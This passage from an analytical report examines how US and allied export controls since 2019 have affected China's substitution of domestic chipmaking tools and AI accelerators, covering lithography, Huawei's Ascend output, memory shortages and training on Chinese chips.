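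The two kinds of control also create different markets for a new supplier. A rule about products leaves many buyers short of the same product, so a Chinese firm that develops a replacement can spread the cost over all of them. A listing guarantees the supplier only the listed firm's business. That may be enough if the listed firm is as large as Huawei, which BIS listed in 2019, but most are much smaller.

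The 2007 goods were probably easier to replace than those Washington cares most about now, since they had previously not been sensitive enough to need a licence for export to China. The firm's own ability also matters. Liu and colleagues found the largest rise in patents among firms that had patented before 2007. Cao and colleagues found that listing did less harm to the firms with the most patents and to those in industries where China was closer to the American frontier. A control is therefore more likely to spur Chinese engineers if they can already nearly make the controlled product.

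The length of follow-up explains only part of the difference in findings. Liu and colleagues followed firms for six years after the rule, and their gains in patents grew over that period, so the listed firms' patents might also recover over a longer period. Albertson and colleagues found that the value of listed firms' intangible assets, which include patents, recovered somewhat in the fourth and fifth years. But revenue at those firms kept falling, so any new inventions had not yet brought customers back.

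Patents are a poor measure of substitution because a firm can patent a component that it never produces reliably. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the patents they counted led to better products. The rare-earth study is stronger on this point because it also covers exports, which depend on foreign customers choosing to buy the product.

All of these comparisons would miss a response by the whole country. Suppose Washington lists a group of chip firms and Beijing reacts by subsidising the entire industry. If patents then rise by 20 percent at the listed firms and by 30 percent at the unlisted ones, a difference-in-differences study will estimate that the controls reduced patenting by about 10 percentage points. That estimate would be right about the harm to the listed firms, but it would leave out the increase that the subsidies caused in both groups, because the method subtracts whatever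 the groups have in common. The studies of listed firms are therefore least informative about the period after 2019, when China's effort to replace foreign chip technology went far beyond those firms.

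## How far has China replaced foreign chipmaking tools since 2019?

Chinese firms supplied 23.2 percent of China's chipmaking equipment by value in 2025, up from 8 percent in 2021, according to estimates by Yole Group, a market research firm, reported in Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026). Most of the gain came in machines that coat, etch and flatten silicon. China still relies almost entirely on foreign suppliers for the machines that print the circuits.

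### The machines and who made them

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film. A lithography machine then projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, the photoresist, and an etching tool cuts that pattern into the film. Cleaning tools remove the remaining photoresist, and a polishing machine flattens the surface for the next layer. Other machines implant charged atoms to change how the silicon conducts electricity, or measure the wafer to catch mistakes. The factory repeats much of this sequence dozens of times, so one unreliable tool can ruin wafers that have already been through weeks of processing.

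In 2019 American, Japanese and Dutch companies sold nearly all chipmaking equipment. The 2019 market shares here are calculated from the 2024 shares and the changes since 2019 published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Dutch firms (mainly ASML) had about 68 percent of world lithography sales, and Japanese firms had most of the rest. American firms had roughly 60 percent of deposition, 63 percent of dry etching (which uses gas instead of liquid) and 67 percent of polishing. Chinese firms had 2 percent of deposition and less than 3 percent of etching and cleaning.

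Five companies still lead the whole industry, according to TechInsights' *Solid CSUB Rebound* (2025): ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which specialises in measurement and inspection.

### From Huawei to whole factories

The United States began by restricting a chip customer, Huawei, which BIS put on the Entity List in May 2019. At the time, 33 of Huawei's 92 core suppliers were American, according to *Semiconductors*, an industry profile from the Berlin think tank MERICS. The direct product rule of 2020 then stopped foreign factories from making Huawei's chips with American tools. SMIC was the obvious replacement for those factories, but BIS added it to the Entity List too that December.

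The Dutch government has kept China from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced lithography tools. In 2018 it licensed ASML to send one to a Chinese customer, but it let the licence lapse in 2019 under American pressure and has not allowed a sale since.

In October 2022 BIS extended its restrictions from named companies to a whole class of Chinese factories. American firms now needed licences to supply or service tools for any plant in China that made advanced memory, or processors of the 14–16 nanometre generation or newer. (Smaller numbers mean newer generations.) Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash memory, lost its American suppliers that year, including their support for machines it already owned.

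Chinese factories could still buy tools from Japan and the Netherlands until those governments added their own rules. Japan began to require export licences for 23 kinds of tool in July 2023. The Dutch did the same for ASML's better immersion DUV machines that September, and for two older models a year later.

In December 2024 BIS applied the direct product rule to chipmaking tools themselves, which let it block some foreign-made machines. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. It also listed 140 more Chinese organisations, this time including toolmakers such as NAURA, which has the widest range of tools of any Chinese supplier, and Hwatsing, which makes polishing machines.

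The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press the allies to go further. It would cover immersion DUV machines and support for those already in China, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). If they refused, Washington could impose the restrictions itself. Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

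The bill had not passed by early December 2026. Its supporters planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Congress was still negotiating the text in late November, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The Dutch parliament warned that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it aims to protect, as reported in The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

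### Why one source has 35 percent and another 23

Chinese-made tools made up 25 percent of the chipmaking equipment in use in China in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, above the official 2025 target of 30 percent, according to the most widely quoted figures, from the China Semiconductor Industry Association (TrendForce, *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%*, 2026). Before the controls, the share was 10 to 15 percent, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

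A Korean newspaper article, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), explains most of the gap between the association's figure and Yole's. It cites JW Insights, a Chinese research firm, which found that Chinese toolmakers received about 23 percent of Chinese chipmakers' equipment spending in 2025 but made 35 percent of the equipment installed.

The 35 percent figure more likely counts machines installed during the year than all equipment already in the factories, as the article describes it. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, also seems to read it as counting the year's installations. The Chinese share of all equipment would be unlikely to rise ten points in one year. If the factories had 100 machines, 25 of them Chinese, and added 20 more, 17 of the new ones would have to be Chinese for the share to reach 35 percent.

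If so, the average Chinese machine costs a little over half as much as the average foreign one, since Chinese machines make up 35 percent of the total but only 23 percent of the spending. The gap is partly due to discounting, but also to Chinese firms selling few of the most expensive machines.

The spending figure is the better measure of how much business foreign suppliers have lost, and an estimate from MIR, another research firm, supports it. MIR found that the Chinese share of spending on wafer-processing tools rose from 10 percent in 2021 to 21 percent in 2025, according to 凤凰网's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026).

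The averages hide large differences between the steps.

| Step | Chinese share of world sales, 2019 | Chinese share of world sales, 2025 | Local share in China, 2025 (Yole) | Local share in China, 2025 (industry association) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 2% | 9.8% | over 30% | over 40% |
| Etching and cleaning | under 3% | 10.2% | over 30% | over 40% (etching only) |
| Polishing | 1.5% (2022) | 12.6% | over 30% | – |
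| Measuring | – | – | about 12% | 25% |
| Lithography | near 0% | 0.2% | under 5% | 18% |

The 2025 world shares come from CSET's update, *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), and Yole's figures come from Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026). CSET uses the revenue that companies report to TechInsights, wherever the sale took place. Its data exclude tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own use, so they could miss some of Huawei's toolmaking.

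China buys about 37 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment, and Chinese toolmakers sell mostly at home, so dividing their global share by 0.37 roughly estimates their share of the Chinese market. In etching and cleaning, their 10.2 percent global share implies a local share of about 28 percent, close to Yole's figure. The same calculation for lithography gives about half of one percent.

The association's 18 percent for lithography therefore can't be a share of spending on the machines that print chips. It may be a count of machines, in which a cheap one, such as a tool for packaging finished chips, counts as much as one of ASML's. Public procurement records also suggest that the Chinese equipment is cheap. In 2025 state-backed bodies placed 421 orders for Chinese lithography tools and components, worth about 850 million yuan. The average order was about 2 million yuan (under $300,000),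 while an advanced lithography machine costs tens of millions of dollars.

Foreign suppliers' sales figures are better evidence that the gains elsewhere are real. The five largest Japanese toolmakers sold 12 percent less to China in the year to March 2026, their first such fall, although the Chinese market was about the same size in 2025 as in 2024. Sales by the three that make wafer-processing tools fell 20 percent. The end of a stockpiling boom may explain some of the decline, since China briefly provided half of Tokyo Electron's sales in 2024, but less stockpiling would also have shrunk the total market, which hardly shrank.

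Toolmakers' revenue is the best guide so far to the local share in 2026. The 27 toolmakers listed in mainland China took in 56.7 billion yuan in the first half of the year, 31 percent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *中 반도체 장비업계 상반기 순익 90% 이상 급증...기업별 실적은 희비* (2026). NAURA alone took in over 20 billion. Revenue growth of that size would lift the local share from 23 percent to about 26 percent if Chinese spending on tools grew by 15 percent, or to 30 percent if spending stayed flat.

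Xinhua also reports that the 27 firms' combined profit nearly doubled. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, examined ten of them and was less positive, because gross margins mostly did not rise with revenue and the two largest profit increases came largely from items unrelated to equipment sales. Chinese suppliers are undercutting one another to win orders, which lowers prices for chip factories but leaves the suppliers less money for research.

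### Half of every new factory

By the end of 2025, Chinese officials were telling chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. The government has not published the rule, and it may not exist in writing. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), which draws on industry contacts, says officials usually reject expansion plans that fall below 50 percent. They make exceptions when no suitable Chinese tool is available, and they mostly apply the rule to older kinds of chip.

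It is unclear whether the half refers to the number of machines or to spending. If half of a factory's machines were Chinese, they would account for only about 36 percent of its equipment spending at the price ratio implied by the 2025 figures.

YMTC wants Chinese suppliers to provide 70 percent of its tools, but its most advanced memory still depends on foreign ones (Li 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*). Earlier that year, American Affairs wrote that YMTC already had a line for advanced memory that used only Chinese tools, and that its third factory would reportedly use only Chinese tools too. The 70 percent target makes those claims look too optimistic.

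Chinese chipmakers have also been removing American tools specifically, much as Alcatel removed American parts from its satellites. They don't always buy Chinese tools instead; SMIC, for example, has expanded with a mix of Chinese and Japanese machines. Many American toolmakers told CSIS in 2025 that their sales to China were still rising because China's chip industry was growing so fast, but by much less than they would have if chipmakers there weren't replacing American tools.

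Customs figures make the decline in American tool sales to China look larger than it is. They show $2 billion of tools shipped directly from the United States in 2025, down by more than a third, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues*. But American companies also ship from factories in other countries, and KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* describes Chinese buyers getting American tools that way.

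The strongest Chinese products are now standard equipment on some production lines. NAURA supplied more than 60 percent of the furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines. Piotech, a deposition specialist, raised its share of one type of coating machine at YMTC from 15 to 30 percent. AMEC, the leading Chinese maker of etching tools, had more than 5,000 etching chambers in customers' factories by the end of 2024.

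Chinese firms have made less progress with the most demanding tools. In 2024 they had less than 1 percent of the world market for atomic layer deposition tools, which build films one layer of atoms at a time and are needed to make the newest chips.

### Immersion machines

SMIC makes its most advanced chips with ASML's immersion DUV machines, which use water between the lens and the wafer to focus the light more finely. By exposing the same layer of a chip several times with slightly different patterns, SMIC can make 7-nanometre-generation chips without EUV, although it has to discard many faulty ones. American Affairs estimates that SMIC has enough immersion machines to process about 70,000 advanced wafers a month.

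China's own immersion lithography machine is years late. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the country's established lithography company, was supposed to finish one for 28-nanometre chips in late 2022. According to American Affairs, the first one reached SMIC in the summer of 2025. The government has since spread the work among several companies, and SMEE now concentrates on simpler machines that don't use water.

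Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai firm, has taken the lead on immersion lithography. Half of it belongs to SiCarrier, a toolmaker controlled by the Shenzhen city government. SiCarrier has close ties to Huawei, though Huawei denies any affiliation. SMIC had begun testing a Yuliangsheng machine by September 2025. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Ramps Up Chip Tool Push, Sets 70% Target by 2027* (2026) still credited SMEE with a 28-nanometre immersion machine under test in February 2026, so either both firms have one or reporters have confused the two.

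*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing immersion lithography machines for limited commercial use in July 2026. It is unclear how much of the technology in them is Chinese. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times investigation that found projection lenses from Zeiss, the German optics company, in Yuliangsheng's machine. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

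China cannot count on getting more German lenses, so a machine that uses them is not yet a full substitute. The ITAR-free Spacebus had the same weakness, because it flew with American chips that Washington later traced. Still, SMIC and Huawei are both testing the machine on their own lines, so its makers have demanding customers who report faults, which SMEE mostly lacked. Huawei is also investing in the suppliers and persuading factories to try their tools. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, calls this "a project management role".

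### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a secure Shenzhen laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine. The team included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

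An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at molten tin, which turns into a hot gas that glows at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for DUV light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. Even an excellent EUV mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, so less than 3 percent is left after ten mirrors.

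In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, unveiled an EUV light source that it said was 90 percent Chinese by components. The source produced 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML needed about 250 watts for a machine that could print roughly 125 wafers an hour. If output rises in proportion to power, a 15-watt machine would print seven or eight an hour. Langdao Silex expects mass production in three to five years.

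A strong light source would not be enough, because the tin gradually dirties the mirrors and the machine has to line up each layer with the one below while heat and vibration move everything slightly. American Affairs argues that ASML's real advantage is making all these parts work together for months. The former ASML engineers may therefore matter most for their experience of this work, which is hard to learn from a dismantled machine. Much of an old DUV machine can be reused, including the parts that move the wafer, but its lenses are useless for EUV.

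Besides the lithography machine, EUV requires its own photoresists and almost flawless masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. Only a few companies, chiefly IMS in Austria and NuFlare in Japan, make the electron-beam machines that write the most advanced of these masks. No Chinese firm is known to have an equivalent in production.

Forecasts for Chinese EUV lithography differ by a decade. In American Affairs' best case, Huawei's network of suppliers makes small numbers of chips with EUV in 2027. That case relies on unconfirmed accounts that SiCarrier received a complete prototype by early 2025. The specialists cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks Beijing may be publicising prototypes partly to persuade Washington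 that US export controls are pointless.

The news since then fits the slower forecasts better. According to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026), a senior Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV lithography, but he did not announce a working production line. A first chip could come years before a machine that a factory would choose to depend on. The secrecy makes any date a guess, but 2028 for a first working chip and 2030 or later for useful production seem compatible with what is known.

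### Did the controls cause it?

China was funding its chip industry well before the United States restricted it. The government launched a national chip fund in 2014 and Made in China 2025, a plan to lead in ten advanced industries, in 2015. MERICS estimates that the fund has invested 686 billion yuan (87.5 billion euros) since its launch. CSIS estimates total public funding at $150 billion.

For years the fund's money did little to change which tools factories bought. Yole estimates that Chinese toolmakers had only 8 percent of their home market in 2021, seven years after the fund began. Factory managers stayed with foreign tools because they worked, their suppliers knew how to fix them, and an untested replacement could ruin many wafers before anyone found the fault.

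CSIS argues that the controls created the demand Chinese toolmakers had lacked, because chipmakers that feared losing their foreign suppliers had a reason to help Chinese ones improve. American Affairs goes further and calls it an error to say that China always pursued self-reliance aggressively. It argues that without the controls, Chinese factories would have stayed reluctant to use inferior local tools.

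Some of the timing supports the view that export controls spurred substitution. China's share of the world market for polishing machines rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, just after the October 2022 controls. The mechanism is fairly clear at YMTC, which lost its American suppliers and turned to AMEC and NAURA. This gave both firms production-line experience they could not have got so quickly otherwise.

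The opposing argument is that China would have made the same progress without the controls, since its 2014 plan already covered the whole supply chain and the Congressional Research Service treats self-reliance as established policy. China also advanced in other industries under Made in China 2025, most obviously electric cars, without a foreign embargo to push it. But chips were among the fields where Made in China 2025 did less well. USCC's *Made in China 2025* (2025), from a commission that advises Congress, attributes this to high entry costs and a few foreign firms' tight hold on the know-how.

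This side has a better argument in MIR's figures. The Chinese share of tools for packaging and testing finished chips rose 17 points, from 19 percent in 2021 to 36 percent in 2025, compared with 11 points for wafer-processing tools. Yet the controls largely did not cover packaging and testing tools until December 2024, so a good deal of substitution happened where foreign suppliers were still free to sell. The comparison is imperfect, because packaging and testing tools are generally easier to make and Chinese buyers may have feared that controls would reach them next.

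CSIS thinks the recent gains were probably in tools for older chips, and the American rules let many factories that make those chips buy foreign equipment. If so, most of the buyers switched before anyone had cut them off. Fear of a future control could explain that, as in the earlier formula where p is only a belief, but so could subsidies and official pressure.

The 50 percent rule can't explain the rise in this period, because officials only began to apply it around the end of 2025. A global shortage of chipmaking tools has also pushed Chinese buyers towards local suppliers lately, but the rise began years earlier. The chip fund is harder to rule out. It made most of its investments in toolmakers in its second phase, which began in October 2019, five months after the Huawei listing. The extra money therefore arrived at almost the same time as the early controls, and Beijing may have directed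 it to tools partly because of them.

If the local share had risen steadily from zero in 2014 to 8 percent in 2021, the same pace would have taken it to between 12 and 13 percent by 2025. It reached 23 percent. By this crude estimate, the controls could have added 10 or 11 percentage points if nothing else had changed after 2021. Their true effect is probably smaller, because new suppliers tend to grow faster once their first products work, and because subsidies also grew.

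The controls probably sped up a shift to domestic tools that Beijing had already paid for but had not managed to force on its own factories. The case for this is strongest for companies like YMTC that were cut off. Those who say the controls backfired include American toolmakers who want their customers back and Chinese toolmakers who like to advertise their success, so their claims deserve some skepticism.

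American inputs also helped the Chinese toolmakers. BIS kept AMEC on a list of trusted buyers until December 2024, which made it easier to import controlled American goods while it took business from American competitors. Chinese firms kept gaining after the restrictions imposed that month. Their share of the world deposition market rose by 2.4 points in 2025, about twice the average yearly gain of the previous five years. This suggests the American goods were not essential, though stocks of imported parts may have helped the firms through that first year.

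## How far have Chinese AI chips replaced American ones?

Forecasts for 2026 put Chinese designers' share of China's AI chip market at about half. In April 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, put China's output at only 1 to 2 percent of the American-led chip industry's capacity. Both figures could be right, because China buys a fairly small part of the world's AI chips and Huawei, its largest supplier, was still filling most of its orders with silicon from Taiwan.

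### What an AI chip needs

AI data centres run on chips called accelerators. Each has one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them that supply the data. A packaging plant joins the dies and memory on a shared base with thousands of fine connections, and software translates a developer's program into instructions for that chip.

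A company can ship only as many AI accelerators as its scarcest component allows. For example, if it had enough dies for 800,000 but enough memory for only 300,000 (hypothetical figures), it could ship 300,000.

Memory also limits how fast a finished chip can answer questions. A chatbot writes a word or part of a word at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the active part of the model from memory. If the active part takes up 48 gigabytes, Nvidia's H200, which reads 4,800 gigabytes a second, can write at most 100 words or parts of words a second for one user. Huawei's Ascend 910C reads 3,200 gigabytes a second, so its limit is about 67. The 910C does arithmetic about three quarters as fast as the H200, so it lags further behind in memory speed than in computing.

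Software is a separate problem, because most AI developers learned to work with Nvidia's tools. Huawei wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Until they do, a Chinese company that switches has to pay engineers to rewrite and test programs that already worked on Nvidia's chips.

### The rules on chip sales

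The first American rule on AI chips, in October 2022, required a licence only for chips that reached both of two limits. One was a data transfer rate between chips of 600 gigabytes a second. The other was a score of 4,800 on a measure now called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992.

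Nvidia escaped this rule by slowing the link, and a year later BIS dropped the link test in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The 2023 changes also required licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies with a Chinese parent, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It had about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best chip at the time but kept very fast memory, which made it much better at running models than at training them.

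The US government began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. It promised in July to grant them, and in August agreed to do so in return for 15 percent of the revenue from the sales. By then the Chinese government had become the obstacle to sales. Its regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied, and officials discouraged companies from buying it.

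The same thing happened with the far more powerful H200. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 (the H200's is about 15,800) and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A maker could export to China no more than half of what it had shipped of the same product to American customers, and an American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment.

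AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers of Nvidia's AI chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold 2.4 billion dollars of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. If all ten buyers received that many, Nvidia sold 100,000 chips at 24,000 dollars each, which is a plausible price. But about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips and had no plans to resume.

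Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent chips to a Beijing customer that BIS would not have allowed to buy them.

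The rule that BIS issued on 16 November 2026 narrows this route. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. That is the computing power of about 760 H200s, far fewer than a leading developer uses. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on to China.

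The rule also covers foreign foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise. The November rule leaves foundries fewer ways to show that a chip is not restricted when BIS has not approved its designer. The aim is to stop Chinese firms from ordering chips through shell companies in third countries, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*.

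China's smaller chip designers are the most exposed to this change because they own no factories. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that three of them quickly tried to reassure investors. Biren said it had already replaced the affected components and services with Chinese or in-house ones, and Enflame and Iluvatar CoreX said production was on schedule. The share prices of Biren and Iluvatar CoreX still fell to their lowest since listing. Even if the companies' statements are accurate, all three will now compete with Huawei for the same few Chinese production lines.

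### Making 7-nanometre chips without EUV

Huawei depends on SMIC and its immersion DUV machines, and the physics of light limits what these can do in one exposure. The narrowest line a machine can print is roughly

k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide an angle of light the lens collects, and k depends on the process and is about 0.28 at best in practice. For an immersion machine this gives 0.28 × 193 / 1.35 = 40 nanometres. Each line needs a gap of the same width, so the pattern repeats every 80 nanometres. In a 7-nanometre-class chip the tightest wires repeat about every 40. (The names of the generations stopped matching any real measurement long ago.)

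SMIC gets round the limit on line spacing by printing every second line, then shifting the pattern and printing the others in the gaps. Using four exposures can halve the spacing again, which makes 5-nanometre-class chips possible. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips made this way by 2022.

Each extra exposure takes machine time. It also adds a chance of error, because the new lines must be placed between the old ones with an accuracy of a few nanometres. A modern 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, by the American Enterprise Institute's count, and about a dozen of the layers need two to four exposures each. The institute estimates that Chinese factories use 1.5 to 2 times as much scanner time per wafer as TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips, does with EUV.

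The errors compound with repeated exposures. If each extra exposure ruins 2 percent of the chips, exposing a dozen layers twice instead of once adds 12 exposures and leaves 0.98¹² = 78 percent of the chips working. Exposing those layers four times instead of once adds 36 exposures and leaves only 48 percent working.

SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, and as few as 20 percent of its chips work, according to the institute. If the extra cost is per wafer and TSMC's yield is 60 percent (an assumption), SMIC would get a third as many working chips from a wafer that cost 1.45 times as much, so each would cost more than four times as much to make. A phone maker with a choice of foundries would not pay that, but Huawei has no such choice. A customer buying an accelerator also pays for memory, packaging and the designer's profit, so the final price rises by much less.

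The process also still depends on foreign help. The machines need specialist maintenance about every six months, and ASML's own engineers often do it.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei shipped about 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025, but most contained dies made by TSMC. The American Enterprise Institute says the dies came from wafers imported before American sanctions took effect. That is hard to reconcile with the direct product rule of 2020, which had already stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. Other companies probably ordered at least some of the dies on Huawei's behalf, a practice the foundry rules are meant to end.

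Huawei's 2025 shipments are therefore a poor measure of what China can manufacture. The test comes in 2026, when the stockpile runs down and SMIC has to take over. Huawei is aiming for 1.6 million dies that year. The 910C contains two, so if all the dies went into chips like it, Huawei would have 800,000 accelerators, no more than in 2025. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (2026), by Fedasiuk and Torres, who also wrote the institute's report, says that Huawei is on the cusp of making advanced AI chips by the millions. That is true of dies, but probably not yet of finished accelerators.

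SMIC seems to have enough lithography machines to meet the target. About 80 dies of this size fit on a wafer. Even if only 20 percent of them worked, SMIC would need 100,000 wafers a year, or about 8,300 a month. According to American Affairs, it has enough immersion lithography machines for 70,000 a month.

The institute's own estimate of capacity is much higher, at several million 7-nanometre wafers a year from the 90 or so immersion machines China bought in 2024 alone. The American Affairs figure is safer to use, because the institute assumes the machines run at full speed every hour of the year. The institute also wants Congress to restrict these tools, so it has a reason to stress what they could do.

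Huawei doesn't publish its output, so the evidence on 2026 is indirect. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the chip had sold out there by late August, and that buyers who wanted Nvidia H200s still could not fully replace them with Chinese chips. The sellout shows strong demand, but not whether Huawei doubled production or missed its target.

SMIC's reported growth does not show how far Chinese AI chips have replaced American ones either, because most of its capacity is for older kinds of chip. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that SMIC's capacity rose by about 10 percent in the year to September 2026, to the equivalent of 1.12 million eight-inch wafers a month. The 8,300 twelve-inch wafers in the calculation above are equivalent to about 19,000 eight-inch wafers, or less than 2 percent of that total.

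### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory now seems to limit Chinese AI chip production more than logic does. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. BIS placed it under export controls in December 2024 with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), so Chinese accelerator makers have had to rely on stockpiles, evasion or new Chinese suppliers.

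The obvious new supplier is CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. HBM consists of DRAM dies stacked and wired together vertically, so CXMT already has some of the expertise needed to make it. It reportedly aimed to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026, four years after SK Hynix. But in late November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. CXMT was still having a record year, and high profits on ordinary memory may have slowed its move into HBM, since a production line can't make both at once.

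Huawei ships what it calls its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but has not named the manufacturer. If the dies inside come from Chinese factories, China has made more progress than its memory companies have announced. If they come from a foreign stockpile, the memory is only a partial substitute, like the Chinese lithography machine with German lenses.

Rising prices suggest that supplies are short. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about 37,000 dollars) for its new Ascend 950DT, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent. By Huawei's published plans, the 950DT does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of Nvidia's H200.

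### Half of China, a sliver of the world

A share of the Chinese market and a share of the world's computing power answer different questions. If few Chinese accelerators go abroad, the two are linked by

world share = share of the Chinese market × China's share of world purchases

If China bought 6 percent of the world's new AI computing power and Chinese designers supplied half of that, they would have 3 percent of the world total. Supplying the entire Chinese market would raise their share to only 6 percent.

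Chinese companies' share of China's AI chip market will probably rise well above half. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes both firms as set to dominate AI server sales in China. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) reports that analysts expect Chinese designers to reach a 90 percent share.

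But a rising domestic share need not mean more Chinese chips. Suppose China buys 100 units of computing power, half of them foreign, and imports then fall from 50 units to 10. The domestic share rises from 50 to 83 percent even though China buys no more domestic chips than before, and its total new computing power falls by 40 percent. Nvidia's halt in November could have this effect on the figures for 2027.

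The estimate of 1 to 2 percent covers only what Chinese factories make. It leaves out the TSMC dies in Huawei's 2025 shipments and the American chips that Chinese companies bought legally, rent abroad or obtained through smugglers. Nobody has a reliable count of the smuggled chips, so the computing power that Chinese developers can use is less certain than either share suggests. It is almost certainly greater than Chinese production alone would provide.

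### Models trained on Chinese chips

Running a finished model is the easier job for a substitute chip, because the work can be divided among many small groups of processors. Training a large model ties tens of thousands together for weeks, and a fault in one can stop or corrupt the whole run. Huawei trained a 718-billion-parameter model of its own on about 6,000 Ascend processors in 2025. (Parameters are the numbers that a model learns.)

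Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company, went much further with LongCat-2.0, released on 30 June 2026. Meituan says it trained the model from scratch on 50,000 Chinese AI chips, as reported in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026). The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active at a time, and its training data contained more than 30 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. It scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6.

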